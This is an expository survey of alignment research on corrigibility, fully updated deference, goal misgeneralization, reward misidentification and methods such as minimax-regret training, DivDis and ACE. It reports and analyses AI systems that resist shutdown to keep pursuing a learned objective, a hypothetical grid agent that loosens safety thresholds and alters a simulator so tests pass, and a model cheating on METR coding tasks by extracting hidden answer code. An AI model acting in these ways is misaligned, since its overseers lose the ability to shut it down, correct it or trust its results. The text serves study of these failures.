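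Finding the best pair is usually too slow, because it involves planning for everything the robot might come to believe. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies some games that can be solved quickly. In its example, a person and a robot build a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one before the robot adds the last. A wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

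Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot gives this only a 0.2 probability. She puts her block at the side. A robot that assumes she acts as if she were alone reasons that someone who wants the wide shape would always do this, and that someone who wants the tall shape would do it half the time. The probability of the wide shape rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33.

The tall shape is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. She therefore has no way to get the wide shape, and assuming that she is more rational does not help. The same thing happens whenever the robot's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3.

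Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead considers what a person would do if she anticipated this literal interpretation. If she wants the tall shape, she should put her block on top, because that leaves the literal robot in no doubt, so if she puts it at the side, she must want the wide shape. This reasoning works only if the imagined literal robot sometimes makes mistakes. If it always chose its best action, it would complete the tall shape either way, and someone who wanted that shape would have no reason to prefer the top.

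They prove that one round of this reasoning solves the whole game if it gives each goal its own signals and the person loses nothing by sending them.

The result depends on people choosing their actions as the robot expects. Suppose a person who wants the tall shape isn't trying to teach the robot and picks the side half the time. It then builds the wrong shape half the time. If its initial probabilities are correct, it fails in 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of all cases, whereas the literal robot fails in 20%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that earlier work raised this concern, but argue that their robot gives people more control over the outcome. They tested it only on this two-goal example, without human participants.

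### When the reason to defer runs out

In these models, a robot defers because it expects to learn from the person. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an online article on AI alignment, describes what happens when the robot can learn in some other way.

Suppose an AI thinks two objectives are equally likely and sees people about to switch it off. Its best compromise would score 5 under either objective. The people know which objective is right and would score 6 without the AI, so shutting down is better than compromising. But if the AI avoided shutdown, worked out the right objective by watching people, and then pursued it, it might score 10. Because the AI can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown.

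We can't solve this by making the AI believe it will never learn which objective is right. Deferring was worthwhile only because people's behaviour depends on the right objective and is therefore evidence about it. If some uncertainty can't be resolved, the AI can only average over it, and then it acts as if it had one fixed reward.

One reply is that an AI that has learned the right objective, and pursues it better than people could, should carry on, because resisting shutdown does harm only if the AI has learned the wrong objective. Arbital accepts that a prior which reliably led to the right objective would largely solve the problem, but holds that nobody knows how to write one. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour and is unsure only which colour that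 is. It could ask any number of questions about colour without discovering that filling the universe with paperclips is the wrong goal.

A more modest reply is that uncertainty can be useful even if it doesn't last. While the AI is still learning, people can inspect what it has inferred and correct its prior. This helps only if they notice the errors before the AI stops deferring.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that an ordinary programming error can mean that a robot never has an incentive to defer to a person. In its example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ. This robot expects the risky action to be better whatever θ is, so it ignores the person's recommendation. In 5% of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is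 1, so it loses 50 points. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and no game can earn more than 2, so the expected result is negative whatever the person does. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

The designer could program the robot to always obey a shutdown command. The person can then recommend the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the command works if it can. Rewarding shutdown generously makes the working robots shut down too. Compensating a robot for exactly what it would lose by shutting down fails if avoiding the command brings even a slight benefit.

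Carey also considers a proposal by Milli and colleagues in which the robot obeys for a trial period and keeps obeying if it can't predict people's orders. But if the robot can't tell a good action from a bad one, its predictions may look perfect during the trial, and it may choose the bad action from then on. He recommends a shutdown module small enough to verify, in a robot with a slight incentive to keep the module, and thinks CIRL could describe such a system.

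Carey's examples don't contradict the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's beliefs about the reward are correct. *Human Control* (2023) similarly proves that a CIRL agent obeys shutdown requests if it already knows the person's values, controls whether it shuts down, and never receives an unnecessary request. Outside such restricted conditions, a CIRL agent can often fail to obey shutdown requests.

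### Optimizing a reward fixed in advance

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines what happens if a very capable agent maximizes a proxy that its designer fixed in advance, without ever asking about the intended objective. The proxy is *consequentialist*, meaning it scores only outcomes, not how the agent achieved them. For example, an agent that maintains a power grid's software might earn reward for preventing outages and passing simulated safety tests. It could then loosen the thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns and alter the simulator so that the tests still pass.

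The researchers compare two baselines. An agent that knows nothing about its environment or the objective is useless but mostly harmless. An agent that skilfully maximizes an unrelated reward may do much worse, because it can rearrange the world to suit that reward. They call a result catastrophic if its expected value is below a threshold V† between these two baselines. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy r̂ must contain at least this much information about the true reward r*:

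I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) · KL(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

V̄ and σ̄ are the mean and standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximizes the best unrelated reward. KL measures how far apart the two numbers are when treated as probabilities. A capable agent has some probability of achieving each outcome, averaged over possible environments, and p is the highest of these probabilities. Dividing by p accounts for the designer not knowing in advance which outcomes will be achievable, which means the proxy has to be right about many alternatives.

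If V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.01 and p is one in a million, the minimum is only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. The bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are. If one outcome in a thousand is safe, about 10 bits are enough to identify a safe one. The researchers expect the real requirement to be prohibitive because describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, but the length of a full description doesn't determine the bound. The theorem is therefore worrying in practice only if safe outcomes are extremely rare or p is much smaller than one in a million.

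The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups.

A third theorem shows that if the options open to an uninformed agent differ in value, then for any amount of information, however small, some proxy improves on the uninformed agent's result, provided that the agent optimizes it only weakly. In the proof, a penalty for departing from the uninformed policies limits the optimization. The theorem doesn't establish how large a designer should make the penalty.

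The researchers suggest that the agent could instead keep learning about the objective, partly by asking the designer about outcomes it is unsure of, but they leave open when this would prevent catastrophe. Asking might avoid much of the increase that comes from dividing by p, because an agent that already knows which outcomes it can achieve needs to ask only about those.

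## How training produces a correlated goal

Unlike the robots in the last section, a network trained directly on a reward keeps no list of candidate objectives. So it has no reason to slow down or ask a question when goals that earned the same reward in training conflict.

### Telling a wrong goal from a breakdown

An agent that flails about earns little reward, and so does one that skilfully pursues the wrong thing. To tell them apart, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a run τ. On one, the run comes from an *agent*, which has a goal R and acts to achieve it. On the other, it comes from a *device*, which follows a fixed rule d for responding to whatever is in front of it. Averaging over the possible goals and rules gives

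p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R) and p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d),

where η is the prior probability of each goal or rule. A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agt is, on average, larger than p_dev. Bayes' rule then indicates which goals the agent is likely to be pursuing. This is inverse reinforcement learning again, with a trained network in place of the person.

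The researchers tried the test on a small grid, where each possible goal was to reach a particular square. In one run, the system headed for the place where the target used to be. This run was about 8 million times more probable under the agent explanation than under the device explanation. In another run, the system moved at random until it happened to reach a memorized path, and the test put the probability that this run came from an agent at 7%.

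The researchers scripted these runs, so the result shows only that the test can separate clear cases. They acknowledge that choosing a useful prior over goals is hard in larger environments, and that the calculation soon becomes intractable. For the video games described below, they proposed a goal that fitted the agent's behavior.

### Why the wrong goal can be easier to learn

Two conditions must hold before training can produce this kind of failure:

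- The training environment is varied enough for the agent to learn skills that work in new situations. Otherwise it tends to memorize a sequence of moves and breaks down when anything changes.
- Some other goal correlates with the intended one in training but comes apart from it in the new environment.

Langosco and colleagues consider both conditions easy to meet, since most realistic tasks need varied training and complex environments contain many things that accompany success. But meeting them doesn't guarantee failure. Whether the network fails depends mostly on which goal its inductive biases favour.

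A correlated goal may rely on simpler features. If a coin is always at the right-hand end of a level, an agent can reach the coin by going right and avoiding obstacles, without learning to recognize it.

A correlated goal may also provide more frequent feedback. The agents in these experiments used an *actor-critic* method, in which one part of the network, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from the current situation, and another, the actor, chooses the moves. Training strengthens moves that turn out better than the critic expected. If the agent needs a key to open a chest, the critic's estimate can rise when the agent picks up a key, so training can reinforce collecting keys well before any chest opens. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but has produced people who care more about food and love.

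### Coins, cheese and keys

In CoinRun, the agent's only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained it on 100,000 generated levels with the coin always against the wall at the right end. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles.

Even an agent that ignored the coin would sometimes bump into it, so the researchers also measured how often the agent collected an invisible coin. The trained agent missed the coin less often when it was visible, so the coin may have had some influence. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's score.

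Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. In those levels, running to the end earns no reward unless the agent happens to hit the coin, so the reward favours getting the coin over reaching the end.

An agent can learn a correlated goal even when the correlation is imperfect. In a maze game, an agent trained with the cheese always in the top right-hand corner still went to that corner after the cheese had moved. The researchers then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner during training. The agent did better when the region was larger, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.

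In *Keys and Chests*, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes reversed the ratio, which made half the keys useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display.

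The actor and the critic can also learn different goals. In CoinRun, the critic gave high values to scenes at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Its estimate peaked when the agent was just left of the end wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, an actor that shared the critic's goal would have stopped there, but the agent went through the wall in all 114 cases. Its earlier behaviour had fitted "go right" and "go to the wall" equally well, but this result fits only "go right". Predicting what an agent will do from what its critic values can therefore give the wrong answer.

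### Colour, shape and chance

A second maze experiment removed location as a clue. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem). Pursuing yellow things or pursuing lines would have earned the same reward in training, so only the designer's intention makes one of those goals wrong.

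In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that these networks' choices depend on more than a preference for colour over shape. They first noticed that shrinking the image for the network made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about 20% of the time. After they corrected this in a simpler maze, most agents still preferred the gem to a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

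This seems to happen because the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both red and green. An agent that had learned to find the yellow line through the green channel could also respond to a green line as its target, but not a red one. The channel an agent used depended on the random seed, as did some stranger preferences. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and no other did.

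Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found that shape usually mattered more than colour in their mazes, so neither a preference for shape nor one for colour is a general rule. They also trained agents on two targets in succession. After the second stage, agents were still drawn to features of the first target, even when the second target lacked them. If the targets shared a feature, such as being red, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new target's other feature. Reversing the order could therefore produce quite different preferences, so the final training task alone isn't enough to predict them.

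### Failures with more information available

In the examples so far, training gave the agent little or no reason to prefer the intended goal. Shah and colleagues describe cases where the relevant information was available.

The agent that followed a bad guide through the coloured spheres had never been rewarded for following, and nobody had designed the task to produce this failure. During training, the guide sometimes disappeared partway through, so the agent learned to follow it and remember the order of the spheres. The developers had also trained the agent to predict the guide's position, which may have made the guide easier to track.

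Gopher, the language model that output a request for the value of 6, was instructed to give the answer once all the variables had known values. Every example in its prompt had two unknown variables, but it also behaved correctly with one or three. Its parameters did not change during this task, so a model can acquire a correlated goal from its prompt alone.

In another experiment, an agent gained a point for each apple and lost one whenever a monster caught it. Shields earned no points, but they destroyed monsters. Agents trained in 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around, and they learned to collect shields. In 200-step tests, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Training had rewarded them for apples and never for shields, but an agent that overvalued shields lost few points in the first 25 steps.

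Continuing to learn during use may not prevent the damage either. An agent that earned points for chopping trees, and never stopped learning, cut down nearly all of them before it learned to leave some standing. The trees eventually grew back, but in a version where they couldn't, the agent drove them extinct.

### The same mistake in a learned reward

A reward model fitted to comparisons can learn a correlate of the intended objective before any agent trains on the reward model. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this *reward confusion*, a form of *causal confusion*, in which a model relies on features that merely accompany the right ones.

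In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied three simulated robot tasks. They generated 52,326 comparisons from a known true reward, fitted a reward model to them, and trained a robot using that model. They use *reward misidentification* to mean a learned reward that predicts new comparisons well but leads to poor behaviour when a robot optimizes it.

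| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The robots did optimize the learned reward. In the reaching task, the robot trained on the learned reward scored an average of 45.0 under that reward, compared with 3.4 for the robot trained on the true reward.

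In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded runs approached the mouth from the front. If we count distance in front of the mouth as positive, a spoon 10 cm in front is at +10 and a spoon at the mouth is at 0. A reward for a smaller signed value and a reward for a smaller distance rank these runs in the same order. But a spoon 20 cm behind the mouth is at −20, which scores higher under the first reward than a spoon at the mouth. The robot learned to move the spoon towards the head and even behind it.

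In the reaching task, fast movement was weakly correlated with high reward in the data, so the learned reward gave speed a small positive weight. This made little difference at ordinary speeds. The robot then learned to fold its arm and spin, moving so much faster than anything in the data that even the small weight produced a large reward.

High accuracy on new comparisons was therefore only weak evidence that a model would lead to good behaviour, since they came from the same kinds of run as the training comparisons. Some models with 99.5% accuracy led to worse behaviour than models with 98.5% accuracy that had trained on less data. Random errors in the comparisons also made the behaviour worse, even when the errors followed the Bradley–Terry formula that the learner assumed. The theoretical advantage of noisy comparisons requires unlimited comparisons of every kind of run.

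Missing information caused a different problem in a separate feeding test. The robot succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food and 4.0% when it couldn't. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A robot trained on the true reward with the same limited view succeeded 99.0% of the time, so the failure came from the reward model, which needed information about the food to learn what the comparisons were about.

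### Shortcuts in image classifiers

Classifiers, which take no actions, make similar mistakes. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines *shortcuts* as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. Shah and colleagues collect several examples from earlier work. A skin-cancer classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler. A pneumonia classifier was more likely to diagnose the disease in X-rays from hospitals with sicker patients. Another classifier, whose makers had deliberately shown it wolves only in snow, labelled any animal in snow a wolf.

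For example, suppose a clinic photographs 500 malignant lesions and 500 harmless ones, with a ruler beside 450 of the malignant lesions and 50 of the harmless ones. A classifier that detects only rulers is right 90% of the time, and it will do about as well on new photographs from the same clinic. At a clinic that puts a ruler beside every lesion, it will label every lesion malignant, so its accuracy will fall to 50% if half are harmless.

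Shah and colleagues interpret the first classifier's goal as detecting rulers. Langosco and colleagues are more hesitant about supervised learning, where they find it hard to tell a wrong goal from a lack of capability. A classifier that uses rulers may be unable to recognize cancer at all.

### Cheating on coding tasks

The same difficulty affects measurements of current agents. In June, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its *50% time horizon*, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

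METR normally counts such attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because several of the most informative long tasks then have no data. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, so the two higher estimates are extrapolated far beyond the length of any task. METR considers none of the three estimates robust.

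The figures differ so much because a model's cheating on a task doesn't show whether it could have done the task honestly. If it couldn't, the failure doesn't meet Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization, which requires the system to be capable of the intended task.

Even if the model could have done the task honestly, the cheating wouldn't show what went wrong in training. The automated tests used in training may have given full marks to solutions that exploited them, so the reward itself favoured cheating. That would be misspecification. Or training may have penalized every exploit that came up, but exploits were so rare that "make the tests pass" earned almost the same reward as "do what the task asks". That would be goal misgeneralization. A model with either history might behave the same way in METR's tests.

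As with the delivery robot in the street, telling them apart requires working out how the training process would have scored the same behaviour, but an outside evaluator usually sees only the finished model. METR believes that its prompts and the exact wording of its tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

Training records don't always show whether a model's harmful behavior came from goal misgeneralization or from the feedback it was trained on. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues first suspected goal misgeneralization, since the model might have seen few harmful questions in training. But OpenAI had told the raters who compared answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have preferred the harmful answer. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed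 that the raters would have disagreed, in which case there was no clear training signal for the model to misgeneralize.

### Do these systems have goals?

Some researchers doubt that behaviour like this justifies talking about goals. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can interpret an animal's behaviour because we have a fair idea of its drives, such as feeding and fleeing. With a language model, we are often unsure of both its goals and its beliefs, so its behaviour fits many combinations of the two. This is the problem Levine raised about inferring a goal and a model of the world together.

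*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully models use their abilities when pursuing a given goal, and finds that most do not use them fully. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies an agent moving around a grid and finds that irrelevant cues resembling a goal could affect its behaviour. It also warns that repeated failure may show a lack of ability rather than the lack of a goal.

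The main counterargument is that attributing goals helps to predict behaviour. For each agent, Brown and Young gave each object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would choose more often. The predictions were right for about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores, although nothing in training required an agent's choices between unfamiliar objects to be consistent. This is good evidence that small maze agents have stable preferences, but not that they represent a goal, since a network that heads for whatever most resembles its training target would also choose consistently.

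In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found eleven channels that tracked the cheese in one of Langosco and colleagues' cheese-seeking networks. Replacing the activity in these channels with activity from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the network's preferred move at a fork in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the replacement came from a maze with the cheese in the same place. Changing one of 32,768 activations could often send the agent towards a spot the researchers had chosen.

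But the network didn't always head for the cheese. When the routes to the cheese and the top right-hand corner diverged, three measurements of distance predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the agent would get to the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always predicting that it would. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network has several goals, which depend on the situation. A sceptic could call them reflexes, one triggered by nearby cheese and another drawing the agent to the corner.

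When something blocks its usual route, an agent with a goal should find another way, while one with a simple reflex should get stuck. These agents find their way through mazes they have never seen, which supports describing them as having goals. If a language model cheats on a coding task, we can check the hypothesis that its goal is to pass the tests by giving it a task where passing them requires something it has never had to do before.

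## Training so that the intended goal is learned

Training rewards a correlated goal and the intended goal equally when both call for the same behaviour. Only situations where they call for different behaviour provide evidence against the correlated goal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) describes a version of this problem for classifiers. If a misleading feature varies with the label in the same way in every training environment, even unlimited data may not reveal which features the classifier should use.

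Developers can sometimes state the reason for a behaviour directly, as they can in documents for a language model. Otherwise, they have to find or create situations in which the intended goal and a correlated goal lead to different behaviour, or ask about such situations. Developers usually don't know the correlated goal in advance, but the task is easy when they do. Langosco and colleagues knew that their CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level, so they could move the coin in 2% of training levels.

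### Why a few counterexamples may not be enough

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, study an agent that trains in many *levels*, such as mazes with different layouts. Let R be the intended goal and R̃ a correlated one, with returns between 0 and 1. They classify levels as follows:

- A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for R̃ is also optimal for R.
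- A level is *C-distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for R̃ falls more than C short of the best possible return under R.

A share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and a larger share β of the deployment levels. The rest are non-distinguishing.

Ordinary reinforcement learning aims to maximize the average return over the training levels, but in practice it only gets within some ε of the maximum. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, at least one policy within ε of the maximum will, in deployment, pursue the correlated goal perfectly and lose more than βC under the intended goal.

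The proof uses a policy that pursues R̃ in every level. This policy loses nothing in the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 in each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In deployment, it loses more than C in a fraction β of the levels.

Suppose a mouse is trained to find cheese in mazes, and the cheese is in the top left-hand corner of 99% of them. The mouse earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the cheese and 0 if it doesn't, and training stops once its average reward is within 0.02 of the maximum. A mouse that always runs to the corner averages 0.99, so it counts as near-optimal. If the cheese is somewhere else in 90% of the deployment mazes, the same mouse averages 0.1.

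The theorem shows that training could produce this mouse, not that it will. Training to within 0.005 of the maximum would rule out a mouse that always runs to the corner, but not one that ignores the cheese in half of the unusual mazes.

### Choosing levels by regret

*Minimax-regret training* looks for the policy whose regret is lowest on the levels where it does worst:

minimize over π the maximum over Λ of G(π; Λ).

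Λ is any distribution of levels, and G is the policy's regret, which is how far its expected return falls short of the best possible return on those levels. In effect, an *adversary* keeps choosing levels where the current policy has high regret, and the agent trains on them.

By the second theorem, any policy within ε of this minimum is within ε of the best possible return in deployment, whatever levels occur there. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in. A single policy can then be optimal in every level, so the minimum is zero. A policy within ε of this minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on any distribution the adversary could choose, including the deployment distribution.

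In the example, the adversary would choose only mazes with the cheese away from the corner. The mouse that runs to the corner would then have a regret of 1, fifty times the permitted 0.02. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy that stays within ε of optimal under every distribution is within ε of the minimax-regret solution.

The guarantee weakens if the agent can't see everything about the level. Suppose that in one maze the cheese is hidden behind one of two identical doors, and the mouse can open only one. The adversary can always force a regret of 0.5 there, so the agent has no incentive to reduce its regret below 0.5 anywhere else. The researchers suggest that a refinement by Beukman and colleagues (2024) could fix this.

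An adversary that looked for low returns rather than high regret would choose mazes where walls block the way to the cheese, because no policy can get any reward there. When the researchers tried this, they found that for most training mixtures, about 80% of the mazes the adversary kept were unsolvable, and the agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes.

### Results in three grid games

Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, and also tried 0% and 100%. They compared three training methods:

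- *Domain randomization* samples levels from a fixed mixture, as in ordinary training.
- *Robust prioritized level replay* samples from the same mixture but keeps the levels with the highest estimated regret and trains on those.
- *ACCEL* also makes random edits to the levels it trains on, such as moving a wall, and keeps the results if their regret is high. In the main experiments, the edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

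The last two need an estimate of regret. One estimate compared the agent's latest return with its highest so far in that level. The other used the exact best possible return, which is feasible to calculate only in simple games.

| Game | Correlated goal | Share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed | Result of regret-based training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the corner | About 10% | All versions succeeded at 1%, some at lower shares |
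| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the dish | About 1% | Most versions did better at lower shares |
| Keys and Chests | Collect keys | About 10% | ACCEL succeeded with exact regret but did worse than domain randomization with estimated regret |

With exact regret, ACCEL was robust in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was the least robust of the regret-based methods, and each of the weaker versions failed when the share was too low. These failures were goal misgeneralization, because the agents still did well in non-distinguishing levels and competently pursued the correlated goal in distinguishing ones.

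The poor result in Keys and Chests came from underestimating regret. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so an agent rarely earns a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return on a level is 0.9, but the agent has never earned more than 0.3. When it earns 0.3, its estimated regret is zero, so the adversary does not choose the level.

The thresholds also depend on how the agent's input represents the game. In Cheese on a Dish, six input channels encoded the dish's position and one encoded the cheese's. When the dish and the cheese had one channel each, domain randomization was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels. We therefore can't treat 1% or 10% as a rule for other tasks.

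Training longer with domain randomization only partly substituted for using a regret-based method. In the dish game, longer training eventually helped when 0.1% of levels were distinguishing. At lower shares, 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization were less effective than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods, though regret-based methods took about twice as much computing time per step.

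### What regret-based training assumes

The method assumes that developers can find distinguishing levels and train the agent on them. But a simulator of the delivery robot's park would contain none. In the grid games, the standard version of ACCEL failed when it started with no distinguishing levels. A version whose edits could move the cheese anywhere succeeded even then, but someone had to include the cheese among the things the edits could move.

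It also assumes that the reward is correct in those levels. Suppose a designer forgot to penalize lava, but her robot happens to have learned to go around it, taking 8 steps when crossing would take 4. Under her reward, the detour loses 4 points, so an adversary that measures regret by this reward will choose maps with lava shortcuts until the robot learns to take them.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that written rewards may be wrong in such unusual cases, and suggest that future methods treat the goal as uncertain in them. They also expect more capable AI systems to make better adversaries. Better adversaries should help find rare levels, but they won't correct the reward.

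### Learning several hypotheses at once

Sometimes developers have examples of situations where the intended goal and an unintended one would lead to different behaviour, but no labels or rewards for those examples. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) addresses this case with a method called *DivDis*. If a classifier's labelled photographs all show cows on grass or camels on sand, the labels fit both "identify the animal" and "identify the background". DivDis learns both rules and lets a person choose between them.

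DivDis trains one network with several outputs, called *heads*. Every head has to fit the labels, but the heads also have to give different answers on unlabelled photographs from the new setting. The loss is

Σᵢ L_xent(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ L_MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ L_reg(fᵢ),

where fᵢ is the prediction of head i, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights.

- L_xent penalizes errors on the labelled photographs.
- L_MI is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled photographs, or how much one head's answers reveal about the other's.
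- L_reg keeps each head's overall proportion of cows and camels close to an expected value, so that no head can call everything a cow.

Rewarding two heads for disagreeing would not ensure that they rely on different features. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs, 25 for each combination of two animals and two backgrounds. A head that identifies the animal and a head that identifies the background agree on 50 of them, and neither head's answer helps predict the other's, so the mutual information between their answers is 0 bits. If the second head instead always gave the opposite of the first head's answer, they would disagree on all 100 photographs while relying on the same feature, and the mutual information would be 1 bit, the maximum.

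A person then labels a few of the photographs on which the heads disagree most, and DivDis keeps the most accurate head. In principle, one labeled photograph of a cow on sand is enough to choose the head.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of waterbirds and landbirds after removing every labelled example in which the bird and background didn't match. They measured accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background a method handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for a pair of independently trained networks. Using labels to choose between those two networks raised the score only to 36.0%, presumably because both had learned to identify the background. With 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than two other methods did with 128.

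It also reached 90.4% on tumour images from an unfamiliar hospital, compared with 86.7% for the best alternative. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, its worst-group accuracy was only 55.0%. A rival method scored 81.1% when the researchers tuned its settings for the worst group, but only 40.6% when they tuned them for average accuracy.

### How often the hypotheses disagree

DivDis works best if the correct hypotheses are statistically independent in the new setting. Suppose the animal and background match in 90 of the 100 unlabelled photographs. The two correct heads then agree 90% of the time and have mutual information of about 0.53 bits, which the loss penalizes.

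Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, address this as part of work on *concept extrapolation*, the problem of applying an intended concept correctly in a new setting when labels are available only from the old one. Their method, ACE, requires only a lower bound on the *mix rate*, the share of new examples on which the hypotheses disagree.

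With two heads and answers of 0 or 1, ACE finds the k unlabelled examples for which the answers (0, 1) are most likely, and the k for which (1, 0) are most likely. It then adds this to the ordinary loss on labelled data:

(1/k) Σ [ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂)] + (1/k) Σ [ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂)].

The first sum runs over the (0, 1) examples and the second over the (1, 0) examples. θ₁ and θ₂ are the two heads' parameters, and ℓ is larger when a head gives the stated answer a lower probability. For 1,000 photographs and a lower bound of 10%, k is 50, so the two sums cover 100 photographs. Training therefore strengthens existing disagreements and leaves the heads free to agree on the other 900.

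The researchers compared the methods on six datasets, varying the mix rate from 10% to 100%. With a lower bound of 10%, ACE did best when the true rate was 10% and got worse as the rate rose. With a bound of 50%, it did best at rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. DivDis peaked at 50%, and a similar method that maximizes disagreement peaked at 100%. So ACE's results still depend on a good guess about the mix rate, though Daniels and colleagues report that developers can infer it without labels. The researchers matched heads to concepts using the true test labels, so the comparison measures how well the heads captured the concepts but not how reliably a person would choose between them.

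ACE was also tested on language models, where the task was to detect *measurement tampering*, in which a system makes its sensors report success without achieving it. ACE was competitive with other methods even though it had no access to the untrusted measurements.

*CoinRun* describes an earlier application of ACE to a game-playing agent. After standard training, the agent recorded the first 50 steps of each of 50 levels in which the coin was placed at random, without receiving any reward. ACE produced two candidate rewards, in effect "get the coin" and "go to the right". The agent could show a person an image of success under each reward and let them pick one. It then trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps.

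| Agent | New levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.5% |
| Standard training | 59.1% |
| Maximizing the average of the two candidate rewards | 65.4% |
| Maximizing the reward a person chose | 71.7% |

The paper presents this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, but the best agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The researchers didn't include an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels, so it is unclear how many of these misses were due to obstacles. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result harder for others to check.

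A person can keep several hypotheses instead of choosing one. *Test-Time Alignment* (2024) describes a method that keeps a set of models and gives more weight to those that do better on a few labelled examples from the new setting.

It is less clear how well these ideas extend to language. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that a related approach, which pushes a network to learn more varied features from its existing data, substantially improved results on images. Language modelling was too difficult a task for the method's assumptions to hold.

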